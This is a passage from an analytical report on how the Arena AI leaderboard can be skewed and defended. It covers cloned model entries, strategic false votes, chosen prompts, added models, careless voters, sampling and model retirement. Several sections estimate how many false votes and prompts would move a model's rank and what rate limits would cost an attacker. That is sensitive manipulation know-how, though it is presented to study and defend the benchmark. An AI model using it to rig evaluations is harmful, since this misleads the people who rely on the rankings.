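Defending against clones by finding and merging them is hard because Arena usually cannot inspect a proprietary model's parameters, and a provider could make small changes to avoid detection. Hays and colleagues proposed a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank that works without knowing which models are clones.

Each provider submits a ranking of its own models, from best to worst, along with the models themselves. Arena collects votes and fits the scores as it does now. It then applies a cap: no model may score above a model that its own provider ranked higher. If $\hat R_k$ is the fitted score of model $k$, the published score of model $j$ is

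$$\check R_j = \min\{\hat R_k : k \text{ is } j \text{ or a model its provider ranked above } j\}.$$

Suppose a provider enters two identical models, Alpha 1 and Alpha 2, each with a true score of 1480. It has to name one as the better model before the votes come in, and it names Alpha 1. By chance, one copy scores 1484 and the other 1476. The provider cannot know in advance which copy will score higher.

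| Lucky copy | Alpha 1, fitted | Alpha 2, fitted | Provider's best score now | Alpha 1, capped | Alpha 2, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha 1 | 1484 | 1476 | 1484 | 1484 | 1476 |
| Alpha 2 | 1476 | 1484 | 1484 | 1476 | 1476 |

Under the present method, the provider's best score is 1484 in both cases. Under the cap, it is 1484 in one case and 1476 in the other, an average of 1480, the same as for a single entry. A rival with a score of 1482 would lose to the provider every time under the present method, but only half the time under the cap.

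This works because the cap never applies to the model a provider names first, and none of the provider's other models can rank above it. The provider's best result therefore comes from a single draw, however many copies it enters.

Hays and colleagues proved that with enough models and enough votes per pair, a provider can gain at most a tiny amount by doing anything other than entering each distinct model exactly once, whatever order it submits. They also proved that if the providers' orders are correct, the cap never increases the largest error on the leaderboard.

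The cap can still make individual scores less accurate. Suppose a flagship with a true score of 1500 gets 1480 by chance, while its smaller sibling gets its true score of 1490. The cap lowers the sibling's score to 1480. The largest error is still 20 points, but the sibling's score is now 10 points too low.

In the simulations, the cap removed nearly all the benefit of cloning when providers ranked their models correctly. Some models in the middle of the board still rose by up to two places, because the clones' battles shifted other scores. The capped rankings were also closer to the true order on all six boards, often by dozens of swaps between neighbouring models. Moderate mistakes in the providers' orders reduced this advantage, and very large ones reversed it.

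### When a provider would misreport its own order

A provider may know which of its models is better and still prefer to report the opposite. Suppose it has a closed model with a true score of 1462 and an open-weight model with a true score of 1460. Neither can win the overall board, but the open-weight model could lead the open-weight list, where its strongest rival has 1461. The scores estimated from votes are 1455 for the closed model and 1464 for the open-weight one. If the provider ranked its models truthfully, the cap lowers the open-weight model's score to 1455, and that model loses first place on the open-weight list. If the provider ranked the open-weight model first, that model keeps its score of 1464 and wins.

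This temptation nearly disappears with enough votes, because the better model's score will almost never fall below the weaker one's. But as the paper acknowledges, a leaderboard with that many votes needs the rule least.

One variant of the rule avoids this problem by applying the cap only within each list. A provider's closed model then can't lower the position of its open-weight model on the open-weight list, because the closed model isn't on that list. Providers that enter one copy of each model do best by reporting truthfully, even when there are few votes. However, two models could appear in opposite orders on the overall board and a narrower list, which could confuse readers. Arena would also have to publish each list separately instead of letting readers filter one ranking.

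If a provider mistakenly ranks its best model second, the basic rule will cap that model's score permanently, no matter how many people vote for it. An uncertainty-aware variant therefore applies the cap only where two models' confidence intervals overlap. If the provider's first choice scores 1440 ± 5 and its second scores 1480 ± 5, the intervals don't overlap, so Arena ignores the provider's order. Identical clones will rarely have scores this far apart, so the cap will usually still apply to them.

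Private testing could also help providers rank their models correctly, as long as Arena leaves the test votes out of the public scores. A provider with three candidates has only three pairs to compare, so ranking them takes far fewer votes than a full ranking.

The hardest problem is timing, because the proofs cover a single round in which all the models and orders arrive before the votes. On a live board, a provider could enter one clone, see a disappointing score, enter another and rank it above the first, and continue until one scored well by chance. Arena could not simply forbid this, because a provider that releases a real improvement also ranks its newest model above the older ones. Hays and colleagues leave this problem open.

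### Clones without luck

In the cases so far, the advantage of entering clones comes from noise, so it shrinks with more votes wherever the models truly differ. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that clones can change a ranking even with unlimited votes if voters have different tastes. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The result carries over to Arena because the standard version of this method fits essentially the same Bradley-Terry model.

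Their example has three options, a, b and c, and three groups of voters.

| Share of voters | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | a | b | c |
| 30% | c | a | b |
| 30% | b | c | a |

Voters choose their favourite over their second choice, and their second choice over their last, each with odds of 10 to 1. Across the population, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so assigning each model a single strength cannot reproduce them.

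When all pairs have equally many votes, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by their average win rate. Option a comes first, about 21 points ahead of b on Arena's scale. Adding an exact copy of c doubles the weight of battles against c, in which b does well and a does badly. This moves b into first place, about 17 points ahead of a. Voters' preferences are the same in both cases, and the win rates are exact, so the change isn't due to chance.

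Cloning c does not help c, since c and its copy both finish behind a and b. A provider that owned only c would have no reason to clone it, but one that owned both b and c could take first place by doing so. You-Rank-We-Rank would not prevent this, because the provider could rank b first and the cap would not change b's score.

The effect is much weaker on a large board. If a and b were otherwise level among 427 evenly matched models, one copy of c would put a gap of only about a third of a point between them. Fifty near-copies would put a gap of roughly 14 points between them. A large family of similar models could therefore affect scores even if its provider did not intend to manipulate them.

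Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment with descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, the standard method gave romance the highest score. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, art scored highest. The readers were simulated and the researchers chose the near-copies, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

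Their remedy weights each option by how different it is from the others, so an option and its near-copy together get roughly the weight that one would have had alone. In the Paris experiment, this kept the scores of the three topics about the same with and without the clones. To use this remedy, a leaderboard would need a trustworthy measure of how similar two AI models are, which You-Rank-We-Rank does not require.

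Social choice theorists have studied this problem since 1987, when Nicolaus Tideman proposed "independence of clones" as a test for voting rules. A rule passes if adding a near-duplicate candidate cannot change the result, except by letting one duplicate win in place of another. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter version of the test to AI leaderboards. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, treats the leaderboard as a game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses the prompt. It finds a stable pattern of play and rates each model by how much a player would lose by switching to it. Adding an exact copy of a model gives the players no new option, so every rating stays the same.

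This would solve the problem of a, b and c, where the win rates are known exactly, but it would not remove the extra draw. Two identical models with a few thousand votes each will have slightly different measured win rates, so the method would rate them as two different models.

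## How many false votes, chosen prompts or added models does it take to move a rank?

Anyone can vote on Arena, so a dishonest provider, a rival or a gambler could try to lift a model by voting for it regardless of its answers. Someone could also vote honestly but choose prompts that suit the model, and a provider could enter extra models whose results help the model it wants to promote. Researchers have tested each of these methods on recorded votes. The effort needed depends mostly on how many honest votes the model already has and how close its score is to those of the models ranked next to it.

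### Why a vote between two models can lift a third

Arena fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models also changes the scores of models that took no part. In the earlier example, A beat B in 60 of 100 battles, B beat C in 60 of 100, and A and C never met. The fit puts A 141 points above C. If we add a model D that has met only C and beaten it in 72 of 100 battles, D is 164 points above C, so it ranks first.

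Now someone adds 20 false votes for B over C. B has now won 80 of 120 battles against C, and its lead over C grows from 70 points to 120. A is still 70 points above B, which puts it 191 points above C and ahead of D, even though nobody cast a new vote on A or D.

On a real board, one vote has a far smaller effect because each model has been compared with many others. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives an informal proof that a vote still affects every model once the board has enough votes.

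### The Borda count

Voting theorists know this weakness from an older rule, the Borda count. Each voter ranks all the candidates. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none.

Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer Ben to Ann, so Ben wins a two-way election. Then Cal enters, and the voters rank the three as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
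| 45 | Ann | Cal | Ben |
| 55 | Ben | Ann | Cal |

Ann gets 2 × 45 + 55 = 145 points, Ben gets 110 and Cal gets 45. Cal comes last, but his entry makes Ann the winner, although no voter has changed their mind about Ann and Ben. Ben would still beat either opponent 55 to 45 in a two-way vote. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, the Borda count can fail to elect a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head.

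*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the Bradley-Terry model ranks options as a Borda count does if every pair meets equally often and votes are unlimited, even when voters have different tastes. The model then orders options by average win rate, as in the earlier example of a, b and c. A candidate's average win rate is her Borda points divided by the most she could have earned, which for Ann is 145/200, or 72.5%. Arena doesn't draw pairs evenly, but it gives rare pairs extra weight, which brings its fit closer to this case.

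Siththaranjan and colleagues also pointed out that such a rule gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If 36 of Ben's supporters falsely rank Cal above Ann, Ann's total falls to 109 and Ben wins by a point, even though the pair they lied about does not include him.

### Simulated vote rigging

To cast useful false votes, an attacker has to know which models wrote the answers before Arena shows the names. Several teams found that software can often recognise an anonymous model from its answers, so anonymity gives only partial protection.

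*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) took about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models and added up to 10,000 strategic votes to promote each model in turn. In one version, a program calculated which result for each new pair would help the target most. This lifted models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. A rule of thumb that needed less computation lifted models by up to 15 places, but it brought 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the full calculation.

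Gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 false votes, or 2% of the total. Models just below a cluster of slightly higher scores were the easiest to move. The models in second to fourth place were harder to lift, partly because they had already been in more battles.

Min and colleagues used a much larger record of about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. With 20,000 new votes, an attacker who voted strategically only in the target model's own battles raised it about four places on average. One who voted strategically in every battle raised it about ten. Even when the target never appeared in the new battles, strategic votes on other models raised it five or six places. When the attacker could not identify the models in half the battles, the attack weakened and the target rose four to six places.

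That paper's abstract describes improving a rank with only hundreds of votes, but a gain of ten places for 20,000 votes averages 2,000 votes per place. The targeted models started at about 92nd on average, far below the top ranks that get the most attention.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), who worked with Arena's developers, studied the top of the leaderboard in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They simulated an attacker who recognises the target model correctly 95% of the time and votes only when it seems to be present. They counted both the false votes and all the prompts the attacker had to submit to find the target often enough to cast those votes.

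| Move | Votes the model already had | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 1st | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker needs few false votes but must send about 65 prompts for each one, because any given model appears in only a small share of battles. Those extra prompts make the attack easier for Arena to notice than the votes alone would.

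### Chosen prompts

Someone who wants to raise a model's rank can do so without casting false votes, by writing prompts of a kind the model handles well and then voting for whichever answer is better. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by finding the language in which each model ranked highest and adding as many as 10,000 copies of recorded battles in that language. Adding Hungarian battles moved Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th, and adding Croatian battles moved Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd. Some ranks moved after only 500 extra prompts. When the team grouped prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematical content instead of language, the largest gain was 14 places, so a filter for unusual languages would not be enough to prevent this.

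These gains are probably overestimates. The team accepted any language with at least 20 battles, and a win rate from 20 battles has a standard error of 11 percentage points, or nearly 80 Arena points. A program that picks the best of about 40 languages for a model will often pick one in which the model was lucky. Copying those few battles thousands of times then makes the lucky result look reliable, but new votes from Hungarian speakers would not repeat that luck. In the team's regression, models rose further when they had fewer battles in their best language, which fits this explanation.

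### Added models

In their third attack, Fleisig and colleagues added up to ten copies of whichever existing model helped the target most. Adding a model helps when the target does much better against it than the target's rivals do. Cal was such an addition in the election, because all 100 voters preferred Ann to him but only 55 preferred Ben to him. Most gains were between one and seven places, but one model rose from 19th to 4th. Unlike a provider that clones its own model, this attacker gets no extra chance at a lucky score and benefits only from changing the target's competition.

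The small board made this attack stronger. Ten copies made up 15% of the enlarged field of 65 models, but they would make up only about 2% of Arena's text board. Each copy was also given a full set of battles that repeated the original's results exactly, including any luck, while a real copy would have to collect new votes.

Adding copies first and then skewing the prompts produced the largest gain in the paper, 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten.

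Models entered with no intent to manipulate the ranks can have a similar effect. When the team removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, some of the remaining models moved by one to four places relative to each other. Removing the same number of battles at random caused some of this movement, but not all.

### Careless votes and fragile leads

Some bad votes come from people who are not trying to rig anything. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) replaced 10% of a set of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones. Llama 2 13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama 2 7B stayed in 21st place. With 5% random votes, Llama 2 13B fell two places, so chance probably explains much of the movement. When the 10% were instead cast deliberately in favor of the target model, all three models rose, Llama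 2 13B to 28th, Mistral 7B to 29th and Llama 2 7B to 17th.

Nobody knows how many of Arena's voters click at random, and random votes are hard to identify. The same team asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and no time limit. The students' agreement with one another ranged from slightly below chance to weak, so a vote that most people would disagree with may still be sincere.

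A small number of votes can decide first place when two models are nearly tied. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Removing three votes changed the top five.

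| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 | 57,477 |
| Arena, images | 28 | 29,845 |
| Arena, web development | 18 | 10,501 |
| Arena, search | 61 | 24,469 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 |

The search finds the most damaging votes to remove, and removing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. The result mainly shows how close the two GPT-4 models were in score. An attacker cannot delete other people's votes, and adding a win over the same weak models would move the score much less, because the fit already assigns a strong model a high probability of beating them.

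The team suggested that MT-bench was more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But it also had only six models, and the gaps between them are likely to be wider than on a crowded leaderboard.

### What it would take on the main board

All these simulations used less data than Arena's text board has now. Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from a quarter of its size to double, and found that the number of strategic votes needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion to the dataset's size. They acknowledged that the text board, with over 5 million votes, would need many more false votes than their dataset did. They did not test any attack on the live ranking, for ethical reasons.

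A simple calculation explains the linear growth. Take a model with $n$ honest votes against opponents of its own strength, and add $m$ false wins against similar opponents. Its win rate rises from one half by $m/2(n+m)$, and near an even contest a full unit of win rate is worth 695 points, so

$$\text{gain} \approx 347\,\frac{m}{n+m} \text{ points}.$$

In late November 2026, the tenth-ranked model was 6.3 points behind the fifth. To gain that many points, a model with 3,000 honest votes would need about 55 false ones, a model with 30,000 would need about 555, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had 84,109, would need about 1,550. The number needed depends more on how many votes the model already has than on the 9.2 million cast across the whole board, and it is lowest when a model is new.

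Finding battles that include a particular model takes longer than voting in them. If Arena drew all 427 models equally often, each would appear in about one battle in 214, so casting 55 votes on one model would take nearly 12,000 battles. But Arena shows new models more often. Zhao and colleagues collected a sample of 100 battles in October 2024, and two unreleased models from one provider accounted for 20% of the answers.

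The effect of a short attack also fades. If the new model later collected 30,000 honest votes, the 55 false ones would shift its score by only about 0.6 points. A provider that wanted a lasting advantage would have to keep casting false votes, which would give Arena more chances to catch it.

### Defences against false votes

Huang, Nasr and colleagues compared defences by how much they add to the cost of an attack, which they wrote as

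$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts or votes, $m$ is now the number Arena allows per account, and the $c$ terms are the costs of an account, of each action, and of building software that recognises the target. Without defences, only the software cost matters, which the team put at $440.

Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive, and rate limits force an attacker to use more of them. With a limit of 50 prompts per account, the 45,000 prompts needed to lift the second model to first place would take 900 accounts. Arena could also refuse to count repeated prompts, which the team estimated would cost an attacker about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for the same attack. However, some honest visitors may leave or behave differently if they have to identify themselves.

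LMArena's May 2025 policy listed bot checks on every chat and vote, daily vote limits for each IP address, detection of malicious users and removal of very frequent prompts. LMArena also delayed leaderboard updates to give staff time to deal with problems, and planned an optional login. Arena's April 2026 policy no longer includes the list, but Arena may still use these measures.

Anomaly detection looks for users whose votes differ from the usual pattern, and it works well against careless attackers. In simulations by Min and colleagues, suspending users who repeated the same vote many times removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. But attackers can hide by casting some ordinary votes. When about a fifth of their votes were ordinary, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its gain.

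The same team tried discarding every vote in which a model with more than a 70% chance of winning had lost. The strongest attacks still gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. The filter would also distort a ranking based on honest votes, because a model that really wins 75% of its battles against another would appear to win all of them.

Skewed prompts need a different defence, since each vote is sincere. Fleisig and colleagues suggested sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. But if a few hundred Hungarian votes counted as much as millions of English ones, an attacker would need very few Hungarian prompts to move the overall score. Fixed weights that reflect how people use the models would avoid this, but someone would have to choose them. Fleisig and colleagues also proposed a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each additional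 similar battle counts for less, though only as a theoretical idea.

For added models, they tested a method based on a variant of the Borda count in which a first place earns one point, a second place half a point and a third place a third. The island nation of Nauru uses it in elections, and strategic nominations appear to work less well there than in Kiribati, which has used the classic count. The leaderboard version first ranks the models by their head-to-head results and then gives each win by the model in place $r$ a weight of

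$$(1-\beta)+\frac{\beta}{r}.$$

When $\beta$ is 0, all wins count equally, as they do now. A higher $\beta$ gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models.

| $\beta$ | Largest gain from added models | Average of each model's best gain | Agreement with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 | 0.946 |
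| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 | 0.852 |

The authors preferred 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average. With an agreement of 0.946, about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models change order. A value of 0.5 seems safer because it lowers both the largest and the average gain and changes the order of about half as many pairs.

The method would also make the scores harder to interpret, because a gap in score would no longer correspond to a particular chance of winning. With $\beta$ at 0.75, a win by the first-ranked model has a weight of 1 and a win by the second has a weight of 0.625. If the two had split their battles evenly, those battles alone would imply odds of 1.6 to 1 in favor of the first, a lead of about 82 points.

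### Has anyone rigged Arena?

The simulations show that false votes would shift ranks if Arena counted them. In a small live test in October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to submit 100 prompts and votes to Arena, and the bot checks did not stop it. They voted only for ties to avoid affecting the ranking. Arena might still have removed these votes before computing the scores, and it has had two years since then to improve its checks.

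There is much less evidence of successful rigging. In a January 2025 note in the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. One anonymous person has since claimed to have moved votes with a script and made money by betting on the result. Arena disputed that such an attack would get past its defences, and the claim remains unproven. Outsiders would have trouble detecting a careful attack, because Arena releases only a fraction of its data.

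Betting gives people with no connection to any provider a reason to try to move a rank. One contract on the prediction market Polymarket pays out according to which company leads Arena's text board at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. Struct's listing *Will Meta have a #1 AI model this year* shows $1.81 million in trades on a similar contract about who would have the best model at the end of June.

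*Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a post by the bot-detection company Castle, reports no proven case of manipulation by bettors on Arena but describes a suspicious case on Spotify. In June 2026 a song briefly topped the US chart, and a betting market paid out on that result. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. Nobody has shown that a bettor bought the streams. A gambler could similarly profit from false votes on Arena, even if they were caught or their effect faded within weeks, as long as the effect lasted until the contract settled.

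## Does it matter which models and prompts are sampled?

Arena chooses which two models answer each prompt, and it can withdraw a model from new battles. A model's sampling rate is the share of battles it appears in. Uneven sampling rates do not change the expected ranking if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, but they can if models have different strengths on different tasks.

When a single strength describes each model, any connected mix of battles leads to the same scores in the long run, and the sampling rate affects only how soon they settle. If one model appears in 34% of battles and another in 3.3%, the second has about 970 votes by the time the first has 10,000. The rough formula $347/\sqrt{n}$ gives standard errors of 11 points for the second model and 3.5 for the first. The second model's score is much less certain, but it is about as likely to be too high as too low.

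When models have uneven strengths, the fit is a compromise, and pairs with more votes have more influence on it.

### Three models, two orders

Suppose model A narrowly beats both B and C, winning 55% of its battles against B and 52% against C. B does much better than A against C, winning 70%.

Let A and B meet $r$ times as often as each of the other pairs. Write $x$ for A's lead over B and $y$ for A's lead over C, both in Bradley-Terry strength, and $\sigma(z)$ for $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The best fit makes each model's expected wins equal its actual wins, so

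$$r\,\sigma(x)+\sigma(y)=0.55r+0.52,$$
$$r\,\sigma(-x)+\sigma(y-x)=0.45r+0.70.$$

Solving these and converting to Arena points gives the following leads.

| $r$ | A's lead over B | A's lead over C | B's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19 | 68 | 87 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 78 | 78 |
| 3 | 12 | 84 | 72 |
| 10 | 27 | 91 | 64 |

With equal sampling, B ranks first because its average win rate is 57.5%, compared with 53.5% for A. If A and B meet ten times as often as the other pairs, their head-to-head results dominate the ranking and A ranks first. A overtakes B when $r$ passes 1.8. Both orders are defensible, since A beats every rival but B has the higher average win rate.

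Ratios like these can occur in practice. LMArena's May 2025 policy gave the ten highest-scoring models a sampling weight of 3 and most other established models a weight of 1. If LMArena drew the two models for each comparison independently in proportion to those weights, any two top-ten models would meet three times as often as either would meet any given model with a weight of 1. In the example, that would be enough to put A ahead, unless the regression corrected for it.

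### How well does one score fit real models?

In early Arena data, the lead of OpenAI's GPT-4 over Llama 2 70B varied widely by topic. LMSYS compared the two models on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using a newer GPT-4 model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on Python game programming but only 53% on film recommendations. Thirty prompts is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. GPT-4's measured lead therefore depends on how many visitors ask for code.

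Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the single-score assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied a win rate of only 60.3%.

To measure this effect, the team multiplied the score gap between related models by a factor $k$:

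$$\ln\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{P(j\text{ beats }i)}=k\,(s_i-s_j).$$

With $k$ set to 1 for unrelated models, the estimates were 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes in one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A $k$ of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. One explanation is that near-copies share most of their traits, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. If ties count as half wins, the rule Arena adopted with Bradley-Terry, the estimates fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

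This matters to a provider measuring how much its new version improves on the old one, because the plain scores understate the difference. It matters less for the ranking, because the factor changes the size of a gap without reversing it. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for it, the order of the leaderboard barely changed. Differences between topics can matter more, since they can change which of two models wins.

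### Which models get the battles

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues used their scripted battles from January to March 2025 to estimate how often Arena showed each provider's models. They reported that the highest single-day sampling rate for any one of a provider's models was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka.

These figures come from daily samples of 100 to 204 battles. OpenAI's is 34 battles out of 100, so its true share that day could have been about 25% to 44%. Reka's is 5 out of 151, so its true share could have been about 1% to 8%. Taking the maximum also inflates the figures for providers with many models, just as picking the best of several private variants tends to select a lucky score. Even so, the gap between 34% and 3.3% is too wide to be due to chance.

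The full list suggests that a model's age and rank mattered more than its owner. The sampling rate of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then almost a year old, never exceeded 1.7%, a lower peak than that of any listed model from the non-profit Allen AI. Microsoft's Phi-4, a new open-weight model, reached 12.6%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best models.

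That is a reasonable policy for a free website whose visitors want good answers. But it gives smaller providers less certain scores, and it gives large providers more of the users' prompts, which are useful as training data.

The two sides also disagreed about open models' share of the leaderboard. Arena objected that a claimed figure of 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and put the correct figure at 40.9%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that 83 open-weight models accounted for 29.7% of the data, and 41 models it classes as fully open-source for 8.9%. These add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure if that is also a share of battles.

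But those 124 models made up 51% of the 243 public models in the study, so an open model received, on average, about 60% as much exposure as a proprietary one.

### When Arena retires a model

Arena cannot keep every model in battles, because some providers switch off access to old models and each extra model takes votes from the others. Under the May 2025 policy, LMArena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" more than three providers offered a strictly better model at the same or a lower price. Singh and colleagues objected that outsiders could not check how Arena applied such a rule.

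"The Leaderboard Illusion" classed 205 of the 243 public models as "silently deprecated" because they had averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. A model could average that few battles without anyone deciding to remove it, because Arena gave most battles to new and leading models.

The figure of 205 also seems to include models that Arena had listed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says 64% of the silently retired models were open, but 64% of 205 is 131, more than the 124 open models in the study. The paper's percentages for each type of licence fit about 167 silent retirements, which is still a large number, and 38 listed ones. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and the May 2025 policy introduced a public list of them from 15 June.

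Retiring models would do little harm if the prompts never changed, because their old results would remain a fair guide. Singh and colleagues simulated what happens when the prompts do change. They invented four models, here called Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm, and gave each pair different chances of winning and tying on two kinds of task. Averaging those chances over opponents, counting ties as half wins, gives these win rates.

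| Model | First task | Second task | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 48% | 67% | 57.5% |
| Birch | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Cedar | 53% | 30% | 42% |
| Elm | 27% | 63% | 45% |

The simulation ran 1,000 battles mostly on the first task and then 1,000 mostly on the second. In one version all four models stayed to the end, and in the other Elm was retired halfway through. Retiring Elm lowered Ash and Elm in the ranking and raised Birch and Cedar.

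Based on the win rates, if each half used only one task, the expected order would be Ash, Birch, Elm, Cedar without retirement and Birch, Ash, Cedar, Elm with it. Elm left before its better task became common. Birch benefited because it no longer faced Elm on the second task, where Elm would have beaten it 80% of the time.

The team chose extreme win rates and removed a quarter of the models at once. Retiring one model out of 427 would have far less effect on the other models' scores. The retired model's own score is more likely to become inaccurate, because it gets no votes on newer kinds of prompt.

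### Keeping the comparisons connected

Retirement can also weaken the links between models. The strengths have a unique, finite best fit only if, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If two groups meet but one wins every battle, the fit keeps improving as the gap between their strengths grows, so the best gap is infinite. A single tie between the groups prevents this if it counts as half a win for each side.

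In another simulation, Singh and colleagues gave seven models known strengths and ran 2,000 battles. The fit recovered the true order when every pair could meet, but it put the four weaker models in the wrong order when only certain pairs could.

The simulation does not show that Arena's network has split. Models that stay in battles for many months meet both older and newer models, which links the generations. But comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 may depend on a long chain of such links. If the chain had ten independent links, each with a standard error of 4 points, the total standard error would be $4\sqrt{10}$, or about 13 points. Changes in the prompts over that period would add further error.

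### The prompts have changed

The mix of prompts can shift without anyone deliberately skewing it. Singh and colleagues wrote that English fell from over 80% of Arena's prompts to nearly 50% by January 2025, but their exact figures for the first and last months show a smaller drop, from 76% in April 2023 to 56.5%. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025.

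The figures after August 2024 come only from battles that included Cohere's models. This probably makes little difference, because users write their first prompt without knowing which models will answer.

A change of this size can shift scores even if no model improves or declines. For example, a model might beat an average rival on 60% of English prompts and 45% of others. If the share of English prompts falls from 80% to 56.5%, the model's overall win rate falls from 57% to 53.5%, and its lead over that rival shrinks from 49 points to 24. On the real leaderboard, the lead would shrink more slowly because older votes still count, but two models released a year apart could have scores based on quite different mixes of languages.

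The most recent documented change came in May 2026, when Arena added votes from converted one-model chats. Arena planned to include such votes retroactively, going back to March, and warned that the scores of models active in those months might shift slightly. It did not say how much these votes had changed the mix of prompts.

Prompts also repeat. In a set of 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025, removing duplicates cut each month's prompts by an average of 20%. About 7% of the prompts from December appeared word for word in January. Some subjects hardly come up. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites a set of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters at the time, so the votes contained little evidence about work on long documents.

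### Choosing pairs and reweighting votes

Arena can deal with uneven sampling either by choosing pairs more carefully or by correcting the regression afterwards. The pair-choosing rule from LMSYS is a form of active sampling, which uses the votes so far to decide what to sample next. If a pair has $n$ votes and its results have an estimated standard deviation of $\hat\sigma$, the rule makes the chance of drawing that pair proportional to

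$$\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}-\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n+1}}.$$

The rule draws each pair of models in proportion to how much one more vote would shrink the pair's margin of error. If the models within each pair are evenly matched, the rule would draw a pair with 100 votes about 31 times as often as a pair with 1,000.

Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that Arena was using this rule and urged it to do so. The gain in precision would probably be small. In a simulation by LMSYS, active sampling reduced the number of votes needed to estimate the scores, which decide the ranking, to a given precision only from 17,200 to 16,400. The reduction was larger for estimating every pair's win rate, from 6,800 to 4,400. The stronger argument for the rule is that it depends on uncertainty rather than on which models are popular.

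Active sampling deliberately makes the mix of pairs uneven, so it needs a correction too. Arena's regression divides the weight of each vote by the probability of drawing that pair. In the example with A, B and C, if A met B ten times as often as either met C, each vote on A against B would count a tenth as much as any other vote, and the fit would put B 19 points ahead, as with equal sampling.

The correction makes the scores noisier. Suppose there are 12,000 battles, with 10,000 between A and B and 1,000 on each of the other two pairs. When the models are about evenly matched, the standard error of the gap between A and B is about 3.4 points without reweighting and 5.7 with it, because reweighting makes the few votes on the rare pairs count for more.

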